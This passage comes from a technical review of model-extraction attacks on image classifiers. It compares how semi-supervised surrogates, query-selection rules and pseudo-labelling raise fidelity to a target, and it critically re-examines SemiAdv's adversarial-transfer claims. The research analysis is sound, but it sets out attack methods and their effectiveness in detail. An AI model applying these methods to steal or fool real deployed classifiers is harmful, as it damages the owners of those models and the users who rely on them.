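| SVHN | Ordinary | 79.25% / 79.48% | 89.47% / 89.87% | 94.25% / 94.71% |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 95.82% / 96.38% | 96.87% / 97.45% | 97.07% / 97.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 53.35% / 53.61% | 73.47% / 73.96% | 86.51% / 87.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 87.98% / 88.79% | 90.63% / 91.39% | 93.29% / 93.99% |

On both SVHN and CIFAR-10, a copy trained using MixMatch with 250 queries was more accurate than one trained the ordinary way with 4,000. With 4,000 queries, the MixMatch copy came within 0.29 percentage points of the target's accuracy on SVHN and within 2.46 points on CIFAR-10.

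Fidelity rose along with accuracy on CIFAR-10, unlike in the toy case, where the surrogate was already good before it used the unlabelled points and had little to gain. The ordinary surrogate with 250 queries disagreed with its target on 46% of test images, but the target was wrong on only 4.25%. Nearly all the disagreement therefore came from the surrogate's errors. Correcting them raises fidelity much more than failing to copy the target's mistakes can lower it.

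The experiment is also weaker evidence about copying a particular network than the fidelity figures suggest. The attacker queried images that the target had trained on, and networks like these usually classify almost all their training images correctly, so the target's 250 answers were probably almost the same as the human labels. Consistent with this, MixMatch's accuracy was 87.98% here and 88.20% when Berthelot and colleagues used 250 human labels.

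### The ImageNet test

Jagielski and colleagues also attacked a much larger target, with 193 million weights, which its developers had trained on a billion Instagram images. It classified 84.2% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. The attacker had ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, treated them as unlabelled, and queried the target with either a tenth of them or all of them.

The target returned soft labels, which the researchers flattened slightly before training. They used MixMatch's sharpening formula, but with a temperature of 1.5, which reverses its effect. For example, (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) becomes about (0.59, 0.25, 0.16).

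For images that the attacker had not queried, the researchers used a rotation loss. This loss needs no pseudo-labels, so it cannot train the surrogate on wrong guesses about the target's answers. The surrogate receives each image rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and a second classifier on top of the same network predicts which rotation was applied. Assigning 25% probability to each rotation gives a loss of −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. To do better, the network has to learn features of upright animals and objects, which it can then use to predict the target's classes.

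The results below are for the larger of two surrogate architectures, with labels for a tenth of the images. The scores are "top-5", which is more lenient because it considers a network's five most likely classes instead of only the first. Accuracy is again listed before fidelity.

| Source of labels | Without rotation loss | With rotation loss |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's own labels | 83.50% / 84.96% | 85.10% / 86.29% |
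| The target | 84.81% / 86.36% | 86.17% / 88.16% |

The rotation loss added 1.8 points of fidelity to the surrogate trained on the target's answers, and about half a point on the smaller architecture. Querying all 1.3 million images without the rotation loss gave 96.24% fidelity, so in this case unlabelled images replaced very few queries. Jagielski and colleagues expected the gains to grow as semi-supervised methods for ImageNet improved.

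### How many mistakes does the surrogate copy?

A surrogate may agree closely with its target (high fidelity) only because both networks are usually right. To find out whether the surrogate has learned anything specific to the target, an attacker needs to look at the images that the target gets wrong. Published results rarely allow this. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) lists the measures used in 44 papers on copying image classifiers, and 26 of those papers reported only accuracy.

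When a paper reports both accuracy and fidelity, some arithmetic can narrow the answer. The surrogate agrees with the target on images that both get right and on images that both get wrong in the same way. The surrogate is accurate on images that both get right and on images where it corrects the target. Subtracting one from the other removes the images that both get right:

fidelity − accuracy = shared mistakes − corrected mistakes

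Corrected mistakes cannot be negative, so the share of images on which both make the same mistake is at least fidelity minus accuracy. For MixMatch with 250 CIFAR-10 queries, that is 88.79 − 87.98, or 0.81 points out of the target's 4.25 points of error. The same subtraction gives these minimums for the other CIFAR-10 results:

| Training | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
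| Ordinary | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| MixMatch | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Shared mistakes also have a maximum, because shared and corrected mistakes together cannot exceed 4.25 points. If shared mistakes exceed corrected ones by 0.81 points, the shared mistakes can be at most (4.25 + 0.81)/2, or about 2.5 points. The MixMatch surrogate with 250 queries therefore repeated between 19% and 60% of the target's mistakes.

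The minimum rises with more queries under ordinary training and falls under MixMatch, as expected from the toy case. But the difference at 4,000 queries is only 0.16 points, or 16 of the 10,000 test images, and these are lower bounds, not measurements. Jagielski and colleagues also reported medians over the last 20 saved versions of each surrogate, so the accuracy and fidelity given for a surrogate may come from different versions. It is therefore unclear from these figures whether MixMatch copied fewer mistakes.

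Some of the mistakes a surrogate shares with its target are not copied from it, since a blurred or unusual photograph may mislead any network. In the ImageNet test, the surrogates trained only on ImageNet's own labels, without the target's answers, still had a top-5 fidelity higher than their accuracy.

Oliynyk and colleagues measured shared mistakes directly. They trained three targets on CIFAR-10 and copied each with a surrogate of the same architecture, using ordinary training and 45,000 hard-label queries on CIFAR-10's training images. Two were ResNet-34s, one starting from random weights and the other from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The third target was a smaller network called SimpleNet.

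| Target | Target's accuracy | Correct answers the surrogate repeated | Wrong answers the surrogate repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.76% | 94.83% | 43.57% |
| ResNet-34, random start | 93.61% | 98.44% | 21.13% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 97.14% | 98.18% | 51.40% |

Even with 45,000 queries, the surrogates repeated only a fifth to a half of the targets' mistakes. The lowest share came from the only pair in which the surrogate was pretrained and the target was not. That surrogate became more accurate than its target, reaching 96.67%. It repeated 1.35 of the target's 6.39 percentage points of error and corrected 4.52, so its fidelity (93.50%) was lower than its accuracy. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that the other two surrogates copied more mistakes because they started from the same kind of weights as their targets.

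The researchers conclude that a target's accuracy limits how closely a surrogate can copy it, because surrogates learn the target's correct answers much more easily than its mistakes. The limit is approximate, since one ResNet-34 surrogate agreed with SimpleNet on 91.95% of images, slightly above SimpleNet's own accuracy. The finding still means that a more accurate target is easier to copy closely.

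### Does semi-supervised training lower fidelity in practice?

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *MExMI*, warned that semi-supervised learning can draw the surrogate away from the target's answers, as in the toy case. Their attack tries to work out which images in the attacker's pool were in the target's training set (membership inference) and gives those images priority. After the last query, an optional step uses MixMatch to train the surrogate on the presumed training images that the attacker has not queried. Because of the risk they warned about, the paper recommends this step only for improving accuracy.

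Fidelity rose anyway. The target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 96.10% accuracy, and the attacker made 16,000 queries. Xiao and colleagues tried three rules for choosing which images to query:

| Rule for choosing queries | Fidelity without MixMatch | Fidelity with MixMatch |
|---|---|---|
| Least certain images | 89.10% | 92.41% |
| Most varied images | 90.16% | 94.06% |
| Images nearest the boundary | 90.14% | 94.07% |

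They attribute the gain to the surrogate's accuracy moving closer to the target's. With the rule that selects the most varied images, the gap between fidelity and accuracy shrank from 0.95 to 0.63 points, so the mistakes the surrogate shared with the target outnumbered the target's mistakes it corrected by a smaller margin. The gap grew slightly with the other two rules.

The pool in these tests included all 50,000 of the target's training images, and MixMatch raised fidelity by 3.9 points. When the pool included none of them, MixMatch raised fidelity by 1.7 points, from 77.40% to 79.11%.

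None of the published results covered here shows fidelity falling on CIFAR-10 or SVHN as it did in the toy case, probably because the surrogates still had enough errors of their own to remove. A fall would be more likely if the surrogate were already as accurate as the target.

### The ceiling set by chance

Even an attacker with unlimited queries would not get a perfect copy by training on the target's answers, because two networks trained on identical data still come out slightly different. The starting weights are random, and so is the order of the training images. Graphics processors add tiny variations because they do not always add the same numbers in the same order.

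Jagielski and colleagues measured how much this matters on Fashion-MNIST. They labelled a training set with the target's predictions and trained ten surrogates on it for each combination of conditions. In the most favourable combination, the surrogates had the same starting weights and image order as the target, so the only remaining variation came from the processor. They then compared the networks' predictions on ordinary test images, adversarial examples and images made of random pixels.

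| Inputs | Fidelity, same start and order | Fidelity, both different |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% |

Matching only the starting weights or only the image order did not help, and gave about 65% on adversarial examples. Matching both helped a little, but no real attacker could do so.

The 93% ceiling is specific to this dataset, on which the networks were about 90% accurate. On SVHN, where the target made fewer mistakes, MixMatch reached 97.61% fidelity. The networks disagreed mostly on unusual images. Nearly all of 90 trained networks agreed on roughly the half of the test images that were most typical of their class.

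Agreement on adversarial examples matters more to an attacker. Two networks that agree on 93% of photographs may agree on only two thirds of altered ones. The researchers built these examples on the target, using the one-step method with ε = 25/255, but an attacker would have to build them on the surrogate. An attack can also succeed when the networks disagree, because the target may choose a different wrong class from the surrogate.

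The ceiling applies to surrogates trained by gradient descent on the target's outputs. The same paper describes another attack that calculates the target's weights directly, by finding inputs at which individual units switch on or off. Copies of digit classifiers with up to 50,000 weights agreed with the originals on all 10,000 test images. But the method works only on networks with a single hidden layer, needs the raw scores to high numerical precision, and took between 150,000 and 1.2 million queries on networks of up to 100,000 weights.

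### Choosing which images to query

Unlike someone with a fixed set of human labels, an attacker can choose which inputs the target labels, and can base that choice on what the surrogate has learned so far. In the toy case, the attacker could query the point at the surrogate's boundary, 6.5, where the target answers "A". The target's boundary must then lie between 6.5 and 9.5. Querying the midpoint, 8, gives "B" and halves the interval again. Six such queries locate the target's boundary to within 0.1 and reveal the mistake that unlabelled data would have hidden. An image classifier's boundary is a surface in a space of thousands of dimensions, so no attacker can locate it this way, but the same reasoning favours querying images that the surrogate classifies with low confidence.

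Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ActiveThief*, turned this into a loop:

1. The attacker queries a random set of images from the pool.
2. The attacker trains a surrogate on the answers.
3. The surrogate predicts class probabilities for every image still unqueried.
4. A selection rule uses these predictions to choose the next images to query.
5. The attacker queries them and trains a new surrogate from scratch on all the answers so far.

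Researchers have compared several rules for choosing which images to query. The uncertainty rule chooses images for which the surrogate's predicted probabilities have the highest entropy (−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). A prediction of (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) has an entropy of 0.20, and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.94, so the attacker would query the second image first. The K-center rule chooses images whose predicted probabilities differ most from those of any image already queried. The DFAL rule chooses images that need the smallest alteration to change the surrogate's answer. A combined rule uses DFAL to make a shortlist and K-center to remove near-duplicates from it.

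The pool was 120,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs, including a validation set, and the targets returned hard labels. The targets classified handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The table gives the surrogates' fidelity, with the best rule in each case:

| Target | Random, 10,000 queries | Best rule, 10,000 queries | Random, 30,000 queries | Best rule, 30,000 queries | Whole pool queried |
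|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.64% | 95.80% | 97.36% | 98.18% | 98.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.75% | 64.20% | 76.82% | 78.36% | 84.99% |
| GTSRB | 67.72% | 72.71% | 83.84% | 86.71% | 93.68% |

Careful selection gained up to five points, but less than two on CIFAR-10. These comparisons overstate the benefit, because the best rule varied and an attacker would have to pick one in advance. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the combined rule reached 61.52%, worse than choosing at random.

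Soft labels, the probabilities returned by the target, helped far more. With 10,000 queries, they raised fidelity from 64.20% to 77.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.71% to 86.90% on the traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, an attacker would have needed about 30,000 hard labels to do as well.

### Combining selection with pseudo-labels

The attacker queries the target with the images the surrogate is least confident about, and uses the surrogate's own predictions as pseudo-labels for the images it is most confident about. *Army of Thieves* (Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) did both with five surrogates of different architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet. The pool was 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and the targets returned hard labels.

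The attacker queried the target on 27,000 training images over ten rounds, plus 3,000 validation images. Under one selection rule, the attacker averaged the five surrogates' probabilities and chose the images with the highest entropy. Under the other, the attacker compared only the surrogates' predicted classes and chose the images on which they disagreed most. If three predict "ship" and two predict "lorry", the target's label will correct at least two of them.

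The pseudo-labelling came after the last query and used ideas from FixMatch. An image received a pseudo-label only if all five surrogates predicted the same class, each with a probability of at least 0.9, and flipping the image left their predictions essentially unchanged. This test is much stricter than checking one network's confidence. The surrogates then trained on strongly augmented versions of the pseudo-labelled images, along with the queried images.

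The strictness did not bring large gains. These are the fidelities of the five surrogates' majority vote under both selection rules, before and after pseudo-labelling:

| Target's task | Entropy rule: before | After | Disagreement rule: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.97% | 83.62% | 83.82% | 84.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.90% | 51.76% | 47.95% | 49.85% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 64.92% | 63.03% | 66.10% | 63.78% |
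| CUBS-200 (bird species) | 41.68% | 42.19% | 36.46% | 33.58% |

Pseudo-labelling raised fidelity by at most two points, and lowered it by two or three in three of the eight cases. Jindal and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance. The surrogates are most confident about classes for which the attacker already has many queried images, so those classes also supply most of the pseudo-labels. Further training then reinforces what the surrogates have learned about these classes, and they lose some of what they had learned about the rarer ones. The researchers had allowed no more than 100 pseudo-labelled images per class, but this limit could not add images to classes in which few qualified.

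The problem should be worse when the target has many classes. The step helped slightly on CIFAR-10, where the ten classes received nearly equal numbers of pseudo-labels. On Caltech-256, a few of the 256 classes dominated the pseudo-labels.

These gains are far smaller than the 35 points that MixMatch added in 2019, but the attacks started under very different conditions. Jagielski and colleagues' surrogate had 250 labels and random weights, and its unlabelled images were the target's own training set. Jindal and colleagues' surrogates had a hundred times as many labels and were pretrained, so they had less left to learn. Most of the images in their pool also showed things outside the target's classes. A CIFAR-10 target has to assign a photograph of a teapot to one of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and a surrogate has little basis for predicting which one.

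Other attacks use the same combination. *An attack framework for stealing black-box based on active semi-supervised learning* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports beating other methods by 3.86% to 26.64% with the same number of hard-label queries. *SemiAdv* (2024) uses a few queried images and local semi-supervised learning to build adversarial examples.

### Pseudo-labels from partly erased images

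A hard label gives only the target's most probable class, even when another class is almost as probable. In *Black-Box Dissector*, for example, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) sent an ImageNet photograph to a classifier of bird species. The classifier gave "Anna hummingbird" a probability of 0.136 and "common yellowthroat" 0.117, each because of a different part of the picture, but a hard-label query would return only the hummingbird.

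The attack tries to recover the second answer by covering up the evidence for the first. It finds that evidence with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to map the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's answer. The target's gradients are hidden, so the attacker computes the map on the surrogate, then replaces a rectangle in the most important area with random pixels. After several attempts, the attacker keeps the version that most lowers the surrogate's confidence in the original label, and sends some of these erased images to the target.

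If the target now classifies the picture as "common yellowthroat", the attacker has learned its second choice. If it still classifies the picture as "Anna hummingbird", the surrogate was probably relying on the wrong part of the picture. Training the surrogate on both versions with the same label then trains it to use other parts. Each altered picture the attacker tests requires one query to the target.

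The method creates pseudo-labels without querying the target network. For an image that the attacker has not queried, it makes several copies and erases a random rectangle from each. The surrogate classifies every copy, and the average of its probabilities becomes the pseudo-label. For example, if the surrogate outputs (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for three copies, the pseudo-label is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The second copy is probably missing the part of the image that the surrogate was relying on.

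MixMatch also averages over altered copies, but it then sharpens the result to make the surrogate more decisive. *Black-Box Dissector* leaves the average soft to make the surrogate less decisive. These soft pseudo-labels counteract the surrogate's tendency to overfit when trained on a limited number of hard labels.

With 30,000 queries on ImageNet photographs, *Black-Box Dissector* reached a fidelity of 82.14% on a CIFAR-10 target, while the best version of ActiveThief reached 76.72%. The improvement was larger on the bird classifier, from 37.68% to 48.46%, when the attack also used the K-center rule to choose its queries.

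Most of the improvement came from querying erased images. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate's accuracy was 80.47% with the full method, 76.12% without the erased queries and 79.02% without the pseudo-labels. Replacing the pseudo-labels with a simpler remedy for overfitting worked almost as well. Doubling the weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps a network's weights small, gave an accuracy of 80.09%. Using the pseudo-labels and the doubled weight decay together gave the best result, 81.65%, so the pseudo-labels still added about 1.5 percentage points.

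## How often do attacks built on the copy fool the target?

In *SemiAdv*, an attacker trains a surrogate on up to 1,600 hard labels and a large pool of unlabelled images, then uses it to build adversarial examples. With 1,600 queries, the targets misclassified 91.29% of these examples on MNIST, 84.91% on Fashion-MNIST and 84.26% on CIFAR-10. This is direct evidence that a semi-supervised surrogate can support an attack. *SemiAdv* also claims large savings over other attacks, but most of that comparison does not hold up when checked against the earlier papers it relies on.

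### The attack

The researchers split each dataset's training images at random into two halves. They trained the target on one half and gave the attacker the other half without labels. The attacker's half had 30,000 images for the digit and clothing datasets and 25,000 for the photograph datasets. The attacker picks some of these at random, sends each one to the target once, and receives a hard label. The researchers limit the attacker to one query per image because attacks that search for an adversarial example by querying must send many versions of the same image, which they argue an owner could notice by counting.

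The pool comes from the same source as the target's training data, which favours the attacker. Unlike the pool in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, it does not contain the images the target trained on, so the target's answers are more likely to include mistakes.

The surrogate's training closely follows MixMatch. It sharpens the surrogate's predictions but applies no confidence threshold, so every unqueried image gets a predicted label, even when the surrogate's confidence is low.

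The researchers built the adversarial examples with IPGD, their modified version of PGD. It starts from the image plus a little random noise. If a step takes the total change past the limit, IPGD undoes the step and tries a smaller one, up to a set number of times. The researchers wanted to use as much of the permitted change as possible because they expected larger changes to transfer better.

The surrogates used two architectures, EfficientNet and Wide ResNet-28, and the targets used three others, GoogLeNet, MobileNet and PreActResNet18. The main results are averages over the six surrogate-target pairs.

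### Results from 100 to 1,600 queries

The table gives the attack success rate first and then the surrogate's similarity to the target:

| Queries | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.38% / 95.21% | 74.17% / 93.94% | 47.47% / 51.68% |
| 200 | 82.34% / 96.71% | 76.06% / 95.69% | 62.05% / 65.00% |
| 400 | 84.55% / 97.16% | 78.49% / 96.18% | 73.75% / 74.26% |
| 800 | 85.92% / 97.58% | 82.12% / 96.54% | 78.87% / 79.80% |
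| 1,600 | 91.29% / 98.61% | 84.91% / 97.72% | 84.26% / 84.87% |

The researchers define similarity only loosely, but they probably mean fidelity, because they compare it with fidelity figures from another paper. The Fashion-MNIST values are surprisingly high. After only 100 queries, similarity already exceeds the ceiling of about 93% that Jagielski and colleagues measured on this dataset, perhaps because their networks were less accurate.

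On CIFAR-10, the first few hundred queries helped most. The attack success rate rose by 26 percentage points between 100 and 400 queries, and by less than 11 points between 400 and 1,600. On MNIST, 100 queries, or about ten per digit, were enough for a 79% success rate.

The abstract of *SemiAdv* reports a success rate above 90% with a few hundred queries on average, but the paper's tables do not support this. At 400 queries, the average success rates on the three datasets were 84.55%, 78.49% and 73.75%. On MNIST, one of the six model pairs passed 90% at 800 queries (EfficientNet against GoogLeNet, at 90.99%), and four did at 1,600. No pair reached 90% on Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 at any number of queries, and the best results were 85.93% and 87.46%, respectively.

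The choice of surrogate mattered most when queries were scarce. With 100 CIFAR-10 queries, the attack success rate ranged from 35.10% for Wide ResNet-28 against GoogLeNet to 61.29% for EfficientNet against MobileNet. EfficientNet averaged 56.26% across the three targets, and Wide ResNet-28 averaged 38.67%. At 200 queries, Wide ResNet-28 was slightly ahead, and at 1,600, all six surrogate-target pairs were between 82.40% and 87.46%.

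Individual results also seem to vary by several percentage points through chance. On MNIST, EfficientNet's success against MobileNet fell from 88.89% to 85.35% when the attacker went from 400 to 800 queries, and there is no obvious reason why more labels would lower it. Wide ResNet-28's success against the same target rose from 83.90% to 95.86% between 800 and 1,600 queries. The tables give no ranges over repeated runs, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

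Targeted attacks, which succeed only if the target gives one particular wrong class, succeeded less often. With 1,600 queries, the rates were 62.46% on MNIST, 58.89% on Fashion-MNIST and 54.73% on CIFAR-10. All three rates are still far higher than the 2.3% that Moshruba and Parsa measured on CIFAR-10 using Papernot and colleagues' older method with many more queries.

*SemiAdv* does not report attacks from a surrogate trained on the same queried images without the unlabelled ones, so it does not measure how much the unlabelled images added to attack success. They probably helped a lot, since adding unlabelled images raised fidelity by 35 points at 250 queries in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments.

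### What counts as a success

The same attack can have quite different success rates depending on which images the researchers count, how much they let the attacker change each image, and how they build the adversarial examples.

*SemiAdv* altered every image in the test set and counted how many the target misclassified. An image that the target already got wrong therefore counts as a success unless the alteration happens to correct the answer. *DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020), whose attack is in the comparison, tested its attack only on images that the target had classified correctly, as did *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget Regimes* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2020).

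The size of the effect is easy to estimate. If the target misclassifies a share e of the unaltered images and the attack fools it on a share s of the others, the reported rate is

R = e + (1 − e) · s

If a CIFAR-10 target misclassifies 8% of ordinary photographs, a reported success rate of 84.26% means that the attack fooled it on 82.9% of the images it had classified correctly, and a reported 47.47% means 42.9%. Counting the target's existing errors as successes inflates weak results more than strong ones. The effect is small on MNIST, where a good network misclassifies about 1% of the digits.

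Success depends far more on how much the attack may change an image. Shukla and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier with at most 1,000 queries per image. They measured the total change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With limits of 5, 10 and 20 on that total, the success rates were 20.10%, 37.15% and 66.67%.

*SemiAdv* gives no number for its limit. It refers to the constraint used in *DaST*, but *DaST* does not state a limit per pixel either. It reports only the average total change, which for the one-step attack was about 5.4 on MNIST and 1.54 on CIFAR-10. The largest change to any pixel must be at least what each pixel would change by if the total were spread evenly. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that minimum is 5.4/√784, or 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, it is 1.54/√3072, or 0.028, which is about 7/255.

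The CIFAR-10 figure is consistent with the common limit of 8/255, but the limit could also be larger. On MNIST the limit could be well above 0.19, because most of the background is already black and steps that would darken it have no effect.

The third choice is how to build the adversarial examples once the surrogate is ready. *SemiAdv* compares four methods on the same surrogates, here with 1,600 queries:

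| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 79.70% | 75.65% | 55.60% |
| Many steps | 83.51% | 81.52% | 75.60% |
| PGD (many steps from a random start) | 89.01% | 82.57% | 81.80% |
| IPGD | 91.29% | 84.91% | 84.26% |

The researchers' modification improved on PGD by only about two points, and on MNIST with 800 queries it did slightly worse. Taking many steps instead of one made a much larger difference, at least on photographs. On CIFAR-10, IPGD with 200 queries (62.05%) beat the one-step attack with 1,600 queries. But in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which built attacks on ordinary networks instead of trained copies, a single step transferred better than ten smaller ones.

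### The comparison with active learning

*SemiAdv* compares its attack with several others and states that all of them had the same limit on changes. However, nearly all the success rates it lists match results in earlier papers to the last digit. These figures very probably come from those papers and so reflect each paper's own targets, limits and rules for counting successes.

The closest competing attack comes from *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack by Active Learning* (Li, Yi and Zhang, 2018). The attacker starts with only 100 images, uses the surrogate to alter them, and queries the target on the altered versions. In the *SemiAdv* comparison, the best variant of this attack had a success rate of 87.58% on MNIST with 1,600 queries and 72.53% on CIFAR-10 with 6,400, so *SemiAdv* appears to do better on both datasets.

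These figures come from Li and colleagues' preliminary experiment, in which the attacker queries every altered image. The comparison therefore leaves out the active learning that gave their attack its name. In the full attack, the attacker queries only the altered images that the surrogate is least sure about and that differ most from earlier queries. They reported that this attack reduced a CIFAR-10 target's accuracy on adversarial examples to 10% after 400 queries, a success rate of 90%. *SemiAdv* reached 73.75% with the same number of queries.

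Li and colleagues also built their final adversarial examples in a single step, whereas the headline figures in *SemiAdv* come from IPGD. The one-step results in *SemiAdv* allow a more equal comparison. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Queries | SemiAdv, IPGD | SemiAdv, one step | Li and colleagues without selection, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47.47% | 30.57% | 54.67% |
| 400 | 73.75% | 47.87% | 63.29% |
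| 1,600 | 84.26% | 55.60% | 65.84% |

With the same kind of final attack, the semi-supervised surrogate was behind at every number of queries except on MNIST, where it led with 100 and 200 queries but was behind from 400 onwards. The better final attack may therefore explain much of SemiAdv's lead, although the two papers used different targets and surrogates, and perhaps different limits.

Chance could also explain part of these gaps. Li and colleagues tested six ways of altering images. The six should have performed alike after the first 100 queries, because the attacker had not yet altered any images, but their average CIFAR-10 success rates over five runs ranged from 42.87% to 54.67%. A ten-point difference between two papers is therefore weak evidence that either method is better.

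### The comparison with data-free surrogates

Zhou and colleagues designed DaST for an attacker who has no images. A second network generates artificial images, the target labels them, and the surrogate learns from those labels. This takes many queries. In one experiment with hard labels, the success rate levelled off only after 20 million.

*SemiAdv* lists success rates for DaST of 53.99% on MNIST and 29.10% on CIFAR-10 with soft labels, and 23.22% and 17.80% with hard labels. These match Zhou and colleagues' results with PGD, which was one of their weaker attacks. The same surrogates did much better with the many-step attack that lacks a random start:

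| Answers from the target | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, no random start | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, no random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 53.99% | 96.36% | 29.10% | 59.71% |
| Hard labels | 23.22% | 64.61% | 17.80% | 28.42% |

With a different surrogate architecture and soft labels, DaST reached a success rate of 93.13% on CIFAR-10, higher than any result in *SemiAdv*, but this may be hard to reproduce. According to the notes for the code, which zhoumingyi posted on GitHub as *DaST*, training on CIFAR-10 is unstable even with fixed random seeds. One logged run collapsed, and another reached 80%.

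In *SemiAdv*, PGD did better than the version without a random start, but in *DaST* it did far worse. The random start alone seems unlikely to explain the 42-point drop on MNIST. The PGD changes in *DaST* were smaller on average (3.99 against 4.81), and the step settings may have differed too, so the attacks that the two papers call PGD may differ greatly in strength.

SemiAdv still has a higher success rate than the hard-label results in the table on both datasets, and it used thousands of times fewer queries. But it also had tens of thousands of real images, while DaST uses none. Hard-label DaST did better than SemiAdv in another test, against an example digit classifier on Microsoft's Azure platform, which misclassified 98.35% of DaST's adversarial examples. That was the experiment that took 20 million queries, and the classifier was simple, with only 91.93% accuracy on ordinary digits.

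The *SemiAdv* comparison includes another surrogate from Zhou and colleagues, an ordinary network trained on the target's training set. *SemiAdv* lists it as needing more than ten million queries, but it needed none because it was trained on the dataset's own labels.

### The comparison with attacks that only query

The other four attacks do without a surrogate network. They search for a successful change to one image at a time by repeatedly querying the target. Shukla and colleagues proposed one of them, the Bayes attack, and tested another, Sign-OPT. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (2019) introduced BO-ADMM, and *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) introduced SignHunter. These are the query numbers for CIFAR-10:

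| Attack | Success listed in *SemiAdv* | Queries listed in *SemiAdv* | Average queries per attack in the earlier paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAdv | 84.26% | 1,600 | – |
| Bayes attack | 70.38% | 7,588 | 75.88 |
| Sign-OPT | 31.87% | 67,939 | 679.39 |
| BO-ADMM | 84.10% | 4,630 | 46.3 |
| SignHunter | 85.00% | 12,510 | 121.00 |

For the first three rivals, the query count in *SemiAdv* is exactly 100 times the earlier one. *SemiAdv* does not explain the factor, but it probably comes from multiplying the queries for one attack by 100 images. The 1,600 queries listed for its own method are the total needed to build a surrogate, which can then attack any number of images.

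The number of queries SemiAdv saves therefore depends on how many images the attacker wants to alter. For ten CIFAR-10 images, the Bayes attack would need about 759 queries, less than half as many as SemiAdv. It would need almost five times as many as SemiAdv for 100 images, and about 470 times as many for the whole test set of 10,000. The abstract's claim of saving "up to 12×" matches none of the ratios in the comparison tables.

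The per-image averages understate the total number of queries because Shukla and colleagues counted only successful attacks. On CIFAR-10, the Bayes attack failed on 29.62% of images after using 1,000 queries on each. Including these failures raises its average from 76 queries per image to about 350, so SemiAdv compares more favorably with it than SemiAdv's own table shows.

Other differences make the success rates hard to compare:

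- Shukla and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 limit is nearly twice the minimum worked out above for *DaST*.
- BO-ADMM uses soft labels and aims for a particular wrong class, yet *SemiAdv* lists its results among the untargeted attacks. Its largest pixel change averaged 0.62 on CIFAR-10, which is more than half the range from black to white and would be easy to see.
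- SignHunter needs to know how much each change raises the target's loss, which a hard label does not reveal. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, it fooled an MNIST target on every image with an average of 11 queries and a CIFAR-10 target on 93% of images with 121. *SemiAdv* lists lower success rates of 91.25% and 85.00%.
- *SemiAdv* gives Sign-OPT a success rate of 47.02% on MNIST, while Shukla and colleagues measured 7.02%. The queries match apart from the factor of 100, so the extra 4 is probably a typing error.

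### Would a confidence threshold help?

Because SemiAdv trains on every guess, its results don't establish whether FixMatch would produce a better surrogate for attacks. FixMatch might help when queries are scarce. With 100 CIFAR-10 queries, SemiAdv's surrogate agreed with the target on only about half the images, and Sohn and colleagues found FixMatch far more accurate than MixMatch with 40 human labels. But FixMatch's confidence threshold could also hurt, because it excludes images the surrogate is unsure about. Many of these lie near the decision boundary, which an adversarial example has to cross.

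Asimopoulos, Radoglou-Grammatikis and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate-guided adversarial attacks*, trained two other kinds of surrogate, a simple neural network and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), using what they call pseudo-labelling. The term may be misleading here, since some researchers call the target's own answers pseudo-labels. Attacks built on these surrogates did about as well as standard black-box attacks such as ZOO, which estimates the target's gradient from queries. Asimopoulos and colleagues compared surrogates with query-only attacks, so their results do not show what a confidence threshold contributes.

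A direct test would compare surrogates trained with and without a threshold, using the same queries and unlabelled pool, by attacking the same targets with the same limit and version of PGD. Neither *SemiAdv* nor the papers behind its baselines include such a test. The success rates of 84% to 91% are therefore evidence for MixMatch-style training, and it is unknown whether they carry over to FixMatch.

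## Does a closer copy make a better source of attacks?

A surrogate that matched its target exactly would have the same gradients, so every adversarial example that fooled one would fool the other. The attacker would in effect have white-box access. It seems to follow that each gain in fidelity raises the attack success rate. If so, unlabelled images should help the attack simply by raising fidelity.

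High fidelity does not guarantee that attacks will transfer, because fidelity compares the two networks' answers, while an attack uses the surrogate's gradients. Suppose an image has only two pixels, a and b, which always have the same brightness in ordinary images. The target answers "light" when a exceeds 0.5, and the surrogate answers "light" when b exceeds 0.5. They agree on every ordinary image, so fidelity is 100%. But the surrogate's score depends only on b, so the attacker changes only b. This has no effect on the target, so no adversarial example transfers.

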